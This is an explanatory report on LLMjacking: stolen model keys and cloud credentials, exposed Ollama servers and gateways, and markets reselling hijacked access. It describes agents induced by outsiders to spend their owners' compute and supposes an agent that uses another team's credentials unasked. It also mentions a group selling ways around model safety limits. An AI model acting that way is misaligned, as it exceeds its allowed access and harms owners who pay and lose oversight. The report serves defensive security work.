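# Resource hijacking of deployed AI agents and what it signals about autonomous misuse

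## What it means to hijack an AI system's resources

Resource hijacking means using another party's model access, computing power, budget or AI agent for one's own ends without permission. The owner usually keeps their files and equipment but is billed for a stranger's work, and sometimes loses the use of the service as well. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in the American nonprofit's catalog of attack techniques for security teams, covers both spam sent through a company's hijacked email and text-message services and the hijacking of AI models hosted in the cloud. Security researchers call the AI version LLMjacking, after "large language model," the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

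Resource hijacking has drawn interest beyond the customers billed for the stolen usage, because attackers can use stolen model access to run AI agents that attack other systems. The agents that companies deploy now hold their own keys and budgets, which makes them worth hijacking too.

### One request and its bill

A company that builds a language model into its product seldom runs the model itself. Its application sends text over the internet to a model server, a machine that runs the model and sends text back. Engineers use the term inference for running a trained model to produce output, as opposed to training it.

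Each request to the provider carries an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a service and identifies the account to charge. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* defines it as "a unique code that identifies your requests." The key does not show who is using it. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares it to a credit card number: anyone who obtains the key can run up charges for the owner.

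When a company reaches a model through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's AWS or Google Cloud, the platform's own identity system checks who is making the request, according to Anthropic's *API overview*. A thief would then need cloud credentials, meaning keys, access tokens or account roles that let their holder use the company's rented computing services. These can be more valuable to a thief than a model key because the same credential may also open storage and servers. Some companies also use a gateway, which is software that passes requests to several model providers and often stores the keys for all of them. Keeping the keys together is convenient for the company but also makes the gateway attractive to a thief.

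Providers meter the work in tokens, which are units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of roughly 3.5 English characters per token. (Security engineers also use "token" for a secret used to log in, which is called an "access token" here.) Providers price input and output text separately. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If a customer-service application sends 2,000 tokens of instructions and question and gets a 500-token answer, the input costs 0.8 cents and the output costs 1 cent, for a total of 1.8 cents.

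Bills and spending warnings both lag behind usage. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's marketplace, Anthropic reports the usage to the marketplace every hour, but the customer is invoiced monthly and pays afterwards. AWS updates the figures in its budgeting tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and tells customers that their costs may exceed a budget before they are notified. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, detailed costs usually appear within a day but can take longer. Google Cloud also offers a cap that pauses a service once estimated spending passes a limit. The cap uses faster estimates, but it is not instant, and the customer still owes any spending over the limit. OpenAI gives the same caveat about its own hard limits and adds that a spending alert alone does not stop traffic.

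Hijackers work within that delay. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an incident in which they made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. The case comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a joint report by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. At the illustrative 1.8 cents a call, those calls would cost about $9,000, and longer requests to more expensive models would cost far more. An intruder working at that pace could start and finish between two refreshes of an AWS budget.

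### What changes when the application is an agent

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The model reads the task and calls a tool, for instance to search the web or run a program. The result goes back to the model as new input, and the model picks the next step. One instruction from a person can therefore set off dozens of metered requests, and later requests tend to include material from earlier steps. Anthropic, for example, counts search results as input both while the model is still searching and in later turns of the conversation. Discounts for repeated text reduce the added cost but don't eliminate it.

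In June 2025 Anthropic reported from its own data that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chat, and systems of several cooperating agents about fifteen times as many. Those averages come from one company and an earlier generation of models, but later research also found that agents use more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) analyzed eight leading models on a standard set of software-repair tasks and found that agentic coding used significantly more tokens than either a conversation about code or a coding problem solved in one go. Anthropic's price list gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. The session costs 58 cents, including a small charge for running time, which is about thirty times the cost of the customer-service request above.

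That is still cheap for an hour of coding. At a company with many agents, large and irregular consumption becomes ordinary, which can make theft harder to notice. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the cloud security company Sysdig, says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that a thief using two billion tokens a day may show up as a spike, while one who uses less might go unnoticed. Presumably, the more the owner uses, the more a thief can use without being noticed.

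An agent also differs from a chatbot in what it holds. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Access*, sort the valuable things within an agent's reach into six categories, which run well past computing power:

- processors, memory and storage
- API keys, cloud account roles and permissions over code repositories
- model quotas, execution time and cloud budgets
- identities, such as an official account or the standing of a software project's maintainer
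- private code and internal documents
- channels such as company email, team chat and approval workflows

A stolen key buys text from a model. Control over an agent's next task may buy any of the above.

### Three ways to hijack

The best-documented way to hijack an AI system's resources is to steal an API key or cloud credential and send requests as though they came from its owner. The provider accepts the valid key and processes the requests. According to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, the holder of the compromised account is responsible for the charges, even if the thief has sold the access to others. Companies that don't use AI can also be victims, and they may have no one watching for AI charges. In several of the incidents behind Google's report, Sugue writes, intruders switched on model services that the victim had never activated.

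Other hijackers don't need to steal credentials, because the owner has put a model server on the internet without requiring a login. In 2026, according to IT Brew, Sysdig found an openly reachable server running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines, that was powering someone else's automated attack tool. No provider meters such a server by the token, so no unexpected invoice alerts the owner. The hijacking still uses the owner's electricity, wears the hardware and slows responses. Researchers can study this traffic with honeypots, decoy systems set up to record what intruders do. A gateway left open is a mixed case, because a stranger can run up charges on its stored keys without seeing them.

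The newest form of hijacking is to get an agent to use its owner's resources for a stranger. Zeng and colleagues call this agent resource hijacking and define it as misuse in which the attacker obtains neither the resource nor the credential for it. For example, an agent may refuse to reveal an API key and then use that key to make a large number of calls for the person who asked. In another of their examples, a project maintainer's agent tests official code on the organization's graphics processors, and an outsider induces it to train the outsider's personal model on them. The agent performs the same operations legitimately at other times. Only the beneficiary has changed, and a log of tool calls or a check for leaked secrets will not necessarily show that. Replacing the key, the standard response to a theft, doesn't help because the agent making the calls is supposed to have it.

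The terms for these distinctions are not yet settled. Sysdig's *What is LLMjacking?* (2026) defines the term by the use of stolen credentials. Elsewhere Sysdig extends it to compromised APIs and exposed endpoints, which would include open servers. Neither definition clearly covers an agent that acts for a stranger without its keys being stolen. Comparing counts of "LLMjacking" from different sources therefore requires knowing which definition each source used. From here on, this report uses the wider definition, in which LLMjacking means resource hijacking aimed at large language models, usually through stolen credentials or open servers.

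### Two neighboring attacks

Hijacking a model is a different crime from stealing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can keep running the model on other hardware, while a hijacker loses access when the owner revokes the key or closes the server. Weight theft harms the developer that paid for the training, whereas the victim of hijacking is typically a customer. The weights of models on open servers are often free to download, so hijackers of those servers want the processor time.

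"Denial of wallet" is an attack meant only to run up a bill. Zeng and colleagues cite recent research on such attacks, in which attackers steer agents into needlessly long chains of tool calls, or make them reason more than they need to, in order to raise costs and degrade the service. Hijacking differs in that the attacker wants the agent's output, and the bill is a side effect.

The two can look identical on an invoice, and intent is not always clear. According to Sugue, one intruder in Google's report monitored the cloud provider's billing interface to measure the cost to the victim. The intruder may have been wary of detection or interested in the damage itself. The harms also overlap. Brucato (2024) points out in *LLMjacking* that a hijacker who uses up an account's quota also locks the rightful owner out of the model.

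### Cryptojacking, the older relative

Brucato's article, which Sysdig published on May 6, 2024, named LLMjacking a few weeks after the company first saw intruders use stolen cloud credentials this way. Sysdig modeled the word on cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Miners earn digital coins by running enormous numbers of calculations on computers. Their main costs are electricity and hardware, which a cryptojacker makes other people pay for. The security company Palo Alto Networks describes mining scripts that run in web users' browsers and mining programs that intruders install on servers. The victim's machines slow down and draw more power.

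The two crimes are very similar. In both, the thief wants to use someone else's computer and doesn't need to steal data or lock files for ransom, and the owner pays for the use. MITRE lists both under the same parent technique.

They differ in speed, to begin with. Mandiant's investigators, whom Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes, contrast the gradual drain of cryptojacking with LLMjacking's large spikes in charges within hours. The place of the work is different too. A cryptojacker has to run software on the victim's machine, where a slow processor may give it away. A thief with a model key uses the provider's computers, so the victim's own machines behave normally and the evidence sits in usage logs and billing records. (An open model server is closer to the old pattern.)

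Cryptomining and hijacked AI models also differ in what they produce. Mining can use any processor to produce cryptocurrency, which has a market price, and the calculations harm only the person paying for them. The value of a model's output depends on what someone can do with it, which is one reason a resale market has developed, and some of those uses harm third parties. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue that securing model access would also spare the wider community "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks."

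Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favor LLMjacking over cryptojacking. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* treats cryptojacking as the closest counterpart to LLMjacking and takes cryptojacking's 20% growth in 2025 as a hint of how large LLMjacking could become. That inference is shaky because, although the growth shows that stealing computing power pays, it also shows that criminals had not abandoned mining more than a year after LLMjacking was named. Both companies also sell security products, which gives them a commercial interest in how serious the threat appears.

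### Autonomous misuse and its two cases

Autonomous misuse is harmful activity in which an AI agent carries out most steps without a person directing each one, whether or not a person set the goal. Much hijacking doesn't fit this definition. In Morin's example of early LLMjacking, a person uses someone else's model to do college homework, which is theft but involves hardly any autonomy.

In one kind of autonomous misuse, a person sets the harmful aim and the agent does the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly go beyond basic prompting and deploy autonomous frameworks of several agents. The attack tool on the open Ollama server was a step in this direction, though Morin told IT Brew that Sysdig saw it only being tested, not used against another third party. This kind of misuse also includes an outsider persuading a company's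 agent to run a long job on the company's processors.

In the other case, an agent hijacks resources while doing an ordinary task, without anyone asking it to. For example, someone tells an agent to finish a slow computation by morning, and the agent finds another team's cloud credentials and uses them.

The victim may be unable to tell whether a person directed an agent to take computing resources or the agent took them without being told to, since either way the trace is a charge that no one at the company remembers authorizing. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the agent was told to do and by whom, which a billing system does not keep. The distinction matters because the two kinds of hijacking have different causes. If more people used agents to hijack resources, that would reflect the price of model access and how easily criminals can steal it, and it could happen even if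 models never took a step that no one asked for. A rise in agents taking resources on their own would point to how developers train them and how much access their owners grant.

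## How keys, cloud accounts and open servers are taken over

The break-in that gave LLMjacking its name, described by Brucato in May 2024, began on a machine running an old version of Laravel, a popular framework for building websites. That version had a flaw that had been public since 2021. The intruders exploited it to copy cloud credentials, entered an Amazon cloud account with them, and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models.

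Sysdig's researchers also found the tool the intruders used to test credentials. It covered ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech. The intruders were probably testing a larger collection of stolen credentials, since a thief with a single Amazon credential would not need to check ten services. Brucato thinks they meant to sell the access.

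The intruders tested whether the account could reach the model by sending requests that the service was bound to reject, because the kind of rejection revealed the answer. A rejected request produces no text to bill, so an owner who watched only the invoice would have seen nothing at this stage.

The activity log was a better place to look, because Amazon's standard log recorded each attempt, including the credential, the model, the sender's address and the error. A run of failed model calls from an unfamiliar address is a clear warning if someone reads the log. The standard log leaves out the text of prompts and answers. Owners have to switch on a separate log for those, and the intruders checked whether this owner had. According to Brucato, the relay software found in the attack traffic is designed to avoid any Amazon key with that second log switched on, supposedly to protect privacy.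 Detailed logging may therefore deter some thieves, but the accounts they do use will tend to keep no record of their prompts, which makes the later uses of stolen access hard to study.

Sysdig had turned on the detailed logging to learn as much as it could about the attack, so the case is better evidence of the intruders' method than of what a typical customer would have noticed.

In 2024 the cloud platforms did not enable models by default, so customers had to request access. The platforms approved requests for some models automatically and required a short form for others. Brucato called this step a speed bump and warned against treating it as a security measure. Intruders have since gotten past it.

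### Credentials in public code and stolen sessions

The report that Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published on November 2, 2026 draws on break-ins at companies in finance, retail, technology and transportation. According to Muncaster, the intruders used model API keys, the keys that programs use to log in to a cloud account, personal access tokens for GitHub (the site where many developers store and share code) and session tokens. A session token is the proof of login that a browser or application keeps so that its user doesn't have to sign in again and again. Someone who copies it can use the service as that user without passing the password check or any second check.

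Sugue reports that thieves took some valid credentials from public GitHub repositories. Keys usually end up there because a developer pastes one into a program to get it working and later publishes the program without removing it.

It is less clear how long such a key stays useful. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, searched a different public collection, the files that people upload to the malware-checking service VirusTotal, and found 647 unique keys for AI services, most of them inside Android apps. About 99.5% no longer worked. The three that still worked were all in recent uploads, and Fishbein suspects that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel what they find. Many of the files were old, so the figure is weak evidence about how long a newly leaked key lasts, though it does suggest that a thief has to act quickly. A GitHub token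 can also be more useful to a thief than any of those 647 keys, since in Google's cases it gave access to a cloud account and not just one model service.

Thieves can also steal keys that developers have kept out of shared code. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords and browser sessions from a victim's computer. An earlier Google report, which SecurityBrief US covered in September 2026, found that some operators of these programs now also target the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which may hold API keys in readable form.

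Intruders already used most of these entry points for other purposes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that stolen or abused identities underpinned 83% of the compromises it examined from the second half of 2025, and it named unpatched software that customers run themselves as another main way in. Those findings cover cloud break-ins in general, but they fit both the Laravel case and the later token thefts. They suggest that a company's exposure to LLMjacking depends heavily on how well it handles ordinary security.

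### What a cloud account adds to a model key

A cloud identity may let a thief change the account as well as send requests. Muncaster describes intruders who used their initial access to raise their own permissions and look for more credentials. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, a group that Google tracks as UNC6993 tried to create additional API keys and enable model services inside victims' cloud projects. An owner who finds and cancels the first stolen key may assume the problem is over, even though the extra keys could still work.

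Another intruder signed victims' accounts up for pay-as-you-go use of premium models. To get around limits on request rates, the intruder repeatedly created service accounts, which are identities meant for programs, and soon deleted them. An owner who later checked the list of current accounts could find nothing wrong. The creations and deletions would appear only in a log of administrative changes.

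Some intruders want the machines more than the models. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* describes an April 2026 case in which someone used a leaked personal access token to enter a company's cloud, set up software for running agents there, and asked the cloud provider for a larger allowance of high-performance hardware. SiliconANGLE reports that Google also saw intruders run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, inside compromised cloud accounts. Google suspects UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group. Because the intruders ran the models themselves, commercial model providers could not monitor their prompts. The account owner's bill would show rented hardware and perhaps no model calls, so an alert on model spending would not go off.

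Account changes are the most useful sign for owners in these cases. A company that has never used a model service can notice when someone activates one, which has to happen before the first charge. This is presumably why Google, as Sugue reports, tells organizations to treat any unauthorized activation as a critical security incident. New API keys, requests for higher hardware quotas and short-lived service accounts deserve the same attention.

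Google's evidence comes from companies that called in Mandiant, so it overrepresents intrusions that someone noticed, often because the charges were large. A thief who used a stolen key sparingly would be less likely to appear in the report. The incidents show that these routes work against real businesses, but not which route is most common. Some intruders specialize in getting in and leave the resale to operators whom Google calls "LLM mixers."

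### Servers that need no credential

By default, the model-hosting program Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but a single setting opens it to the whole internet. Fishbein notes that people commonly change this setting for a harmless reason, such as reaching the model from a second computer. Ollama also doesn't ask for a login by default, so anyone who finds the open server can use it.

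The best-known count of such servers comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which maps devices on the internet. The researchers scanned the internet repeatedly over 293 days and logged 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama servers in 130 countries. China had the largest share, at a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026). The United States, Germany and France were also among the leading countries.

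The total counts all servers observed over time, not the number open at any one moment. Of these servers, 36% appeared in only one observation, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. Some machines may also have been counted more than once, because a home internet connection can change its address. For a hijacker who wants a dependable supply, the relevant number is probably closer to the 23,000, or to the roughly 5,000 that SentinelLABS singled out for combining high capability with an average uptime of 87%.

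NewMaxx (2026) reports a later, higher estimate from the security company Cyera, which put the number of exposed Ollama servers at roughly 300,000 in May 2026. The two estimates may use different methods, so the difference is weak evidence of growth. Cyera's main finding was a flaw that let strangers read parts of an Ollama server's memory, including API keys and other users' conversations. Ollama had released a fix in February, but the release notes did not present it as a security update, and many operators didn't realize they needed it. An intruder might therefore take credentials as well as processor time from an unpatched server.

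Open servers vary a lot in what they offer a stranger. The most common models in the SentinelLABS scans had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and most used a compressed format that fits on ordinary hardware. Such models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones, but no provider is watching the requests or closing abusive accounts. Fishbein and a colleague from Kodem Security scanned about 4,500 machines running eleven kinds of self-hosted AI software and found some much stronger hardware. The open servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video, reported a combined 4.3 terabytes of graphics memory, and some of their processors were built for data centers.

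### What "tool calling" means on an open server

Just over 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, which lets a model act as the core of an agent. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk it found, because a model connected to tools could read internal files or run programs for a stranger.

That would be a serious problem on any server where the connection exists, but the scans could not show how many have one. The 48% comes from descriptions of capabilities that the researchers requested from each server. Tool calling in this sense means that a model can produce a correctly formatted request for a tool, which another program has to receive and carry out. An Ollama server on a hobbyist's computer may list the ability because its owner downloaded a recent model, even with no tool attached. SentinelLABS did see configurations consistent with models that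 search through documents, which hints at real connections on some machines.

The figure applies more clearly to resource hijacking, because a hijacker can keep the tools on their own computer and use the open server only for the model's decisions about what to do next. The server then runs the model for somebody else's agent, even if the server's owner never connected any tools. Nearly half of the exposed servers offered a model that could be used this way, although many of them run small models that would make poor agents for long or difficult tasks.

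SentinelLABS counted 175,000 exposed servers, whether or not anyone had hijacked them. Fishbein's scan came closer to evidence of intrusion. On 14 servers running LocalAI, another program for hosting models, strangers had loaded models whose names matched an automated attack tool. Those 14 were about 21% of the open LocalAI servers, which implies a total of only about 67. Fishbein takes the markers the strangers left behind as a sign that they were not very experienced. The traces show that someone tested a way in, but not that anyone went on to use the hardware. Other evidence points to actual use. Sysdig caught an attack tool using someone else's Ollama server, and an operation called Bizarre Bazaar has sold access to hijacked servers.

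The owner of an open server has less evidence of misuse than the owner of a cloud account. Slow answers and a higher electricity bill have innocent explanations, so an unfamiliar model in the server's list is a clearer sign. Outsiders who spot the problem may also struggle to warn anyone. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and many others were on home connections, which have no security team to contact.

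### Who is looking for open servers

GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning and attacks, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots (decoy servers) between October 2025 and January 2026. It identified two campaigns in the data and judged them very differently.

One campaign tried to trick servers into contacting a machine that the senders controlled, which would prove that the servers had a known type of flaw. It came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries and peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, though it found the scale and holiday timing questionable.

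In the other, much larger campaign, two IP addresses sent 80,469 sessions in eleven days, starting on December 28, 2025. They tried more than 73 model endpoints, the network addresses at which models answer requests. The senders went through every major model family, including models that Ollama can't host, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude. GreyNoise concludes that they were looking for misconfigured proxies that would pass a stranger's request on to a paid commercial model. They asked trivial questions, presumably to learn which model was answering without setting off an alarm. Both IP addresses had a long record of trying to exploit other software, targeting over 200 known vulnerabilities between them, and GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a professional who was building a list of targets.

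That one campaign produced 88% of the 91,403 sessions, so the total reflects one operator's persistence more than the number of people looking for AI servers. A honeypot records only the traffic that reaches it, so GreyNoise could not see how many real servers returned a useful response to the operator or what happened to the list afterwards. GreyNoise predicted that exploitation would follow, which is reasonable given the operator's history.

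An owner could have recognized this probing fairly easily, because real users seldom request dozens of different models within minutes and don't ask each one the same trivial question. But someone who has exposed a server by accident is unlikely to be reading its logs.

### Why a gateway concentrates the loss

The operator in GreyNoise's larger campaign was looking for the kind of access that a badly configured gateway exposes. LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, is a widely used open-source gateway. Companies use it partly to control costs and to avoid depending on a single provider, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

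A company loads its real provider keys into the gateway. Each team or application gets a "virtual key," which only the gateway accepts. When a request arrives, the gateway checks the virtual key and any limits on it, then forwards the request to the provider under the real key. This improves security because employees never handle the provider keys, and the company can cut off one application without disturbing the rest.

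The drawback is that all the real keys end up in one database. In *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for Sysdig, Clark (2026) writes that a single record there often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending cap, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon's model service. Someone who empties a gateway's database can therefore draw on every provider at once, whereas a single stolen model key only lets a thief spend up to the limits of one account. The company also has to replace all the keys before it can be sure the theft is over. Clark compares the damage to the loss of a whole cloud account.

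Attackers can use some gateways without breaking in. In Fishbein's scan, about 24% of the LocalAI servers were passing requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with working keys. The scan also found LiteLLM-type gateways, none of which protected its list of available models. One listed 35 models from several providers. Fishbein takes a visible list as proof that the keys behind it work and can run up charges. But it doesn't show that a stranger could spend money through a particular gateway, since some may show the list to anyone and still require a key before they accept a prompt.

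### LiteLLM's troubles in 2026

Attackers repeatedly targeted gateways in 2026. On March 24, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions appear to have contained a program that searched the machine for secrets, including cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing its releases.

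The poisoned versions did not affect customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway, because that package uses fixed versions of its components. Developers whose systems fetched the newest version automatically were at greater risk. Some of them may not have known they used LiteLLM, since other software, such as agent frameworks, can install it as a component. An affected team could have noticed traffic to the unfamiliar web address. LiteLLM told everyone affected to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

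In April the weak point was the gateway's own login check, where a flaw could let someone without a key send instructions to the database behind the gateway. Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it about 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's global database of security advisories, which many automated alerts rely on. But LiteLLM had posted the warning on its own GitHub page almost four days before it reached the global database. The attacker therefore took more than five days from the first public notice, which is slower than the 36-hour figure suggests.

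The attacker went straight to the three parts of the database that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings, and ignored the tables about users and teams. Clark infers from this choice that the attacker had studied LiteLLM's published code beforehand or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker obtained a working key or used one. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's notice about the April flaw, Dholakia and Jaffer write that the practical impact depends on how each customer has set up the gateway and what the database contains. They had released a fixed version before they published the warning.

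Others did exploit LiteLLM's flaws, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps a public catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reported in May that the agency had added the April flaw. In June, Help Net Security reported that CISA had added a different LiteLLM flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on the gateway's machine. *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that another LiteLLM flaw was among seven added on September 2. The catalog doesn't list the number of victims, and an attacker who breaks into a gateway may want something other than model access. Still, three entries for one product in about four months suggest that attackers have found gateways worth the effort.

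Langflow, a visual tool for building agents and chatbots, also accumulates keys because it lets users store model keys and database passwords inside their workflows. The Langflow servers that Fishbein confirmed all ran a version with a serious flaw, which attackers began exploiting within 20 hours of its disclosure.

After a gateway break-in, the owner may find the clearest evidence in the providers' records. Clark recommends checking each provider's billing for requests from unfamiliar addresses, because a thief who has copied the real keys can bypass the gateway. The company can do this only if it knows which keys the gateway held. Clark warns that application teams often set up gateways without a security review, so a company's security staff may not know the gateway exists.

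## The market in stolen and diverted model access

A thief who steals the contents of a gateway's database may get far more model access than one person can use, and that access could end as soon as the owner notices. The obvious way to profit is to sell it quickly. Sysdig suspected in 2024 that the first known LLMjackers planned to resell access. By 2026, security companies were describing shops that sold access on monthly plans and posted public outage notices.

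Most of this trade runs through relays, which resell model access by forwarding customers' requests through accounts or keys they control. The customer receives a key that works only at the relay, and the model provider sees only the relay's accounts. A company's own gateway works in much the same way, except that the company has permission to use the accounts behind it. Some relays use stolen keys, while others open accounts under false names or share subscriptions they have paid for.

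### Finders, testers, resellers and buyers

Google has started to see a "division of labor" (quoted in Muncaster) between the criminals who break in and those who make money from the access. The trade involves four kinds of work, though one person may do more than one.

Finders steal credentials or search for open servers. The value of these finds is uncertain because many leaked keys no longer work and an open server may run only a small model. Testers then check which keys and servers respond and which models they give access to. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) describes one group in Google's report that kept its test requests small enough to stay below the victims' alert thresholds.

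Resellers pool working access because a single stolen key has a rate limit and its owner can cancel it at any time. Customers barely notice when a pool loses one key, so a shop can sell a monthly plan backed by keys that may last only days. A victim who cancels a stolen key stops their own losses, but the reseller's relay keeps running on other people's keys.

Buyers need no hacking skills. They pay, receive a key and an address, and use the model much as an ordinary customer would. Many may not know where the access came from, and some may not care.

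### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) is the most detailed public description of such a chain. It was published by Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems. Pillar ran a honeypot that imitated AI servers with common configuration mistakes. The honeypot recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, and Pillar linked some of the activity to a shop selling model access.

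They describe an operation with three linked parts. A scattered network of bots searched the internet for exposed AI systems, including Ollama servers that required no login. Machines tied to the shop then checked which models these systems offered and how good their answers were. The shop, which called itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway," offered access to more than 30 model providers without their authorization, at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Its servers were in the Netherlands, with a "bulletproof" hosting company, one that tolerates customers who attract abuse complaints.

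The evidence linking the testing to the shop is stronger than the evidence linking the scanning to the testing. Cohen and Fogel tie the testing machines to the shop's infrastructure, but for the scanning they rely on timing. On average, the tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. They suggest that the operators either ran their own scanners or watched the results of public scanning services. If the operators only read public results, the "scanner" was a service anyone can use, and the criminal part of the chain was shorter than the three-part description suggests.

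Pillar attributes the operation to someone using the name "Hecker," who also went by Sakuya and LiveGamer101. The most direct evidence is the shop's administration page, which displayed the message "Hiii I'm Hecker." The shop also shared technical records with another AI service that people had publicly accused of attacking its competitors. Some of that overlap is weak evidence, because unrelated customers of a large hosting or network company can share the same name servers. Taken together, the evidence makes a reasonable case that one operator ran both services, but it doesn't establish who is behind the alias.

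The published session figures are also slightly inconsistent. Pillar's average of 972 attacks a day implies 36 days of recording, but Cohen and Fogel give the period as 40 days on a longer page about the same research, which would make the average 875. The honeypot may have been offline for four days, or the researchers may have calculated the average before recording ended.

More importantly, the 35,000 sessions came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a different campaign, which was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Pillar found no confirmed connection between that campaign and the shop. The total therefore measures interest in exposed AI systems in general, and only part of it came from Bizarre Bazaar.

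A honeypot also can't show what a paying customer received. An open Ollama server can supply only the models its owner has installed, so a shop offering models from 30 providers would need stolen keys, open gateways or some other source for the commercial models. Pillar's recordings show the operators testing one kind of supply, but not how much of the shop's catalog depended on it.

### LLM mixers and Jet Night

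Google Threat Intelligence Group's report describes "LLM mixers," relays that pool unauthorized model access for sale to criminals. Sugue writes that the operators bundle stolen keys into these services and sell them on underground storefronts at steep discounts.

Duggan, whose small company publishes threat data, notes that Google named two storefronts. The better documented one, Jet Night, advertised an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate plans typically cost $100 to $250, so Jet Night's customers saved 40% to 76%. Heavy users could save much more because legitimate plans usually cap usage.

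Google believes that Jet Night relies on stolen keys to make a profit, and a rough calculation supports this. Google connects the service to a burst of use that left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At normal prices, paying for that usage would take the monthly fees of about 16,000 customers. A lawful business might charge so little for an unlimited plan because it accepts a temporary loss or expects most customers to use very little, but neither would explain why someone else received the bill.

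Accounts differ on who made the requests. Duggan writes that Jet Night itself made the 500,000 calls behind that bill. Tredger (2026), in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, writes more cautiously that Google's researchers linked the service to whoever made them. If Tredger's version is right, Jet Night may have been a customer of the intruder, or the intruder may have run it.

Jet Night also posted outage notices on its Telegram channel, which suggests that customers expected to be told about outages. Because the service ran on other people's keys, it presumably had outages whenever owners canceled several keys at once.

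The two named storefronts in Google's cases show that the business exists and roughly what it charges. Google did not publish a count of mixers or their customers, so its cases do not show how large this part of the market is.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, more than a year before Google's report, Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants over a similar business in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it announced an amended complaint against a group it called Storm-2139. According to that announcement, members collected customer credentials that had been exposed in public sources, used them to reach AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. They also gave buyers instructions for producing prohibited content, including sexual images of celebrities.

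Microsoft divided Storm-2139 into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who generated the images. Google described a similar division of labor in 2026, but Storm-2139 also sold a way around the model's safety limits. Its customers used stolen access partly to get content that those limits would block on an ordinary account.

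The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the operation. After the seizure, members began speculating about who the defendants were and blaming one another. Some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members, and others published the lawyers' personal information. Microsoft later named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whose names it withheld because of possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement.

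The lawsuit disrupted one group and identified several of its members, which technical blocking alone would not have done. It did not end the trade, as Bizarre Bazaar and Jet Night show, and naming a developer in another country does not mean that the developer has been arrested.

The case also weakens Pillar's claim that Bizarre Bazaar was the first publicly attributed LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace, because Microsoft had named people behind the resale of stolen model access eleven months earlier. The claim may still hold for campaigns aimed at open servers.

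### Where theft ends and breach of terms begins

Storm-2139 and Jet Night are fairly clear cases of theft because the access came through another customer's credentials. Many relay operators do not steal from other customers, and some pay for everything they use.

| Source of the relay's access | Who bears the cost | Whose rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and cloud accounts | The customer who owns them | The owner's and the provider's |
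| Open model servers and gateways | The owner of the server or gateway | The owner's |
| Many accounts opened to collect free allowances | The provider | The provider's |
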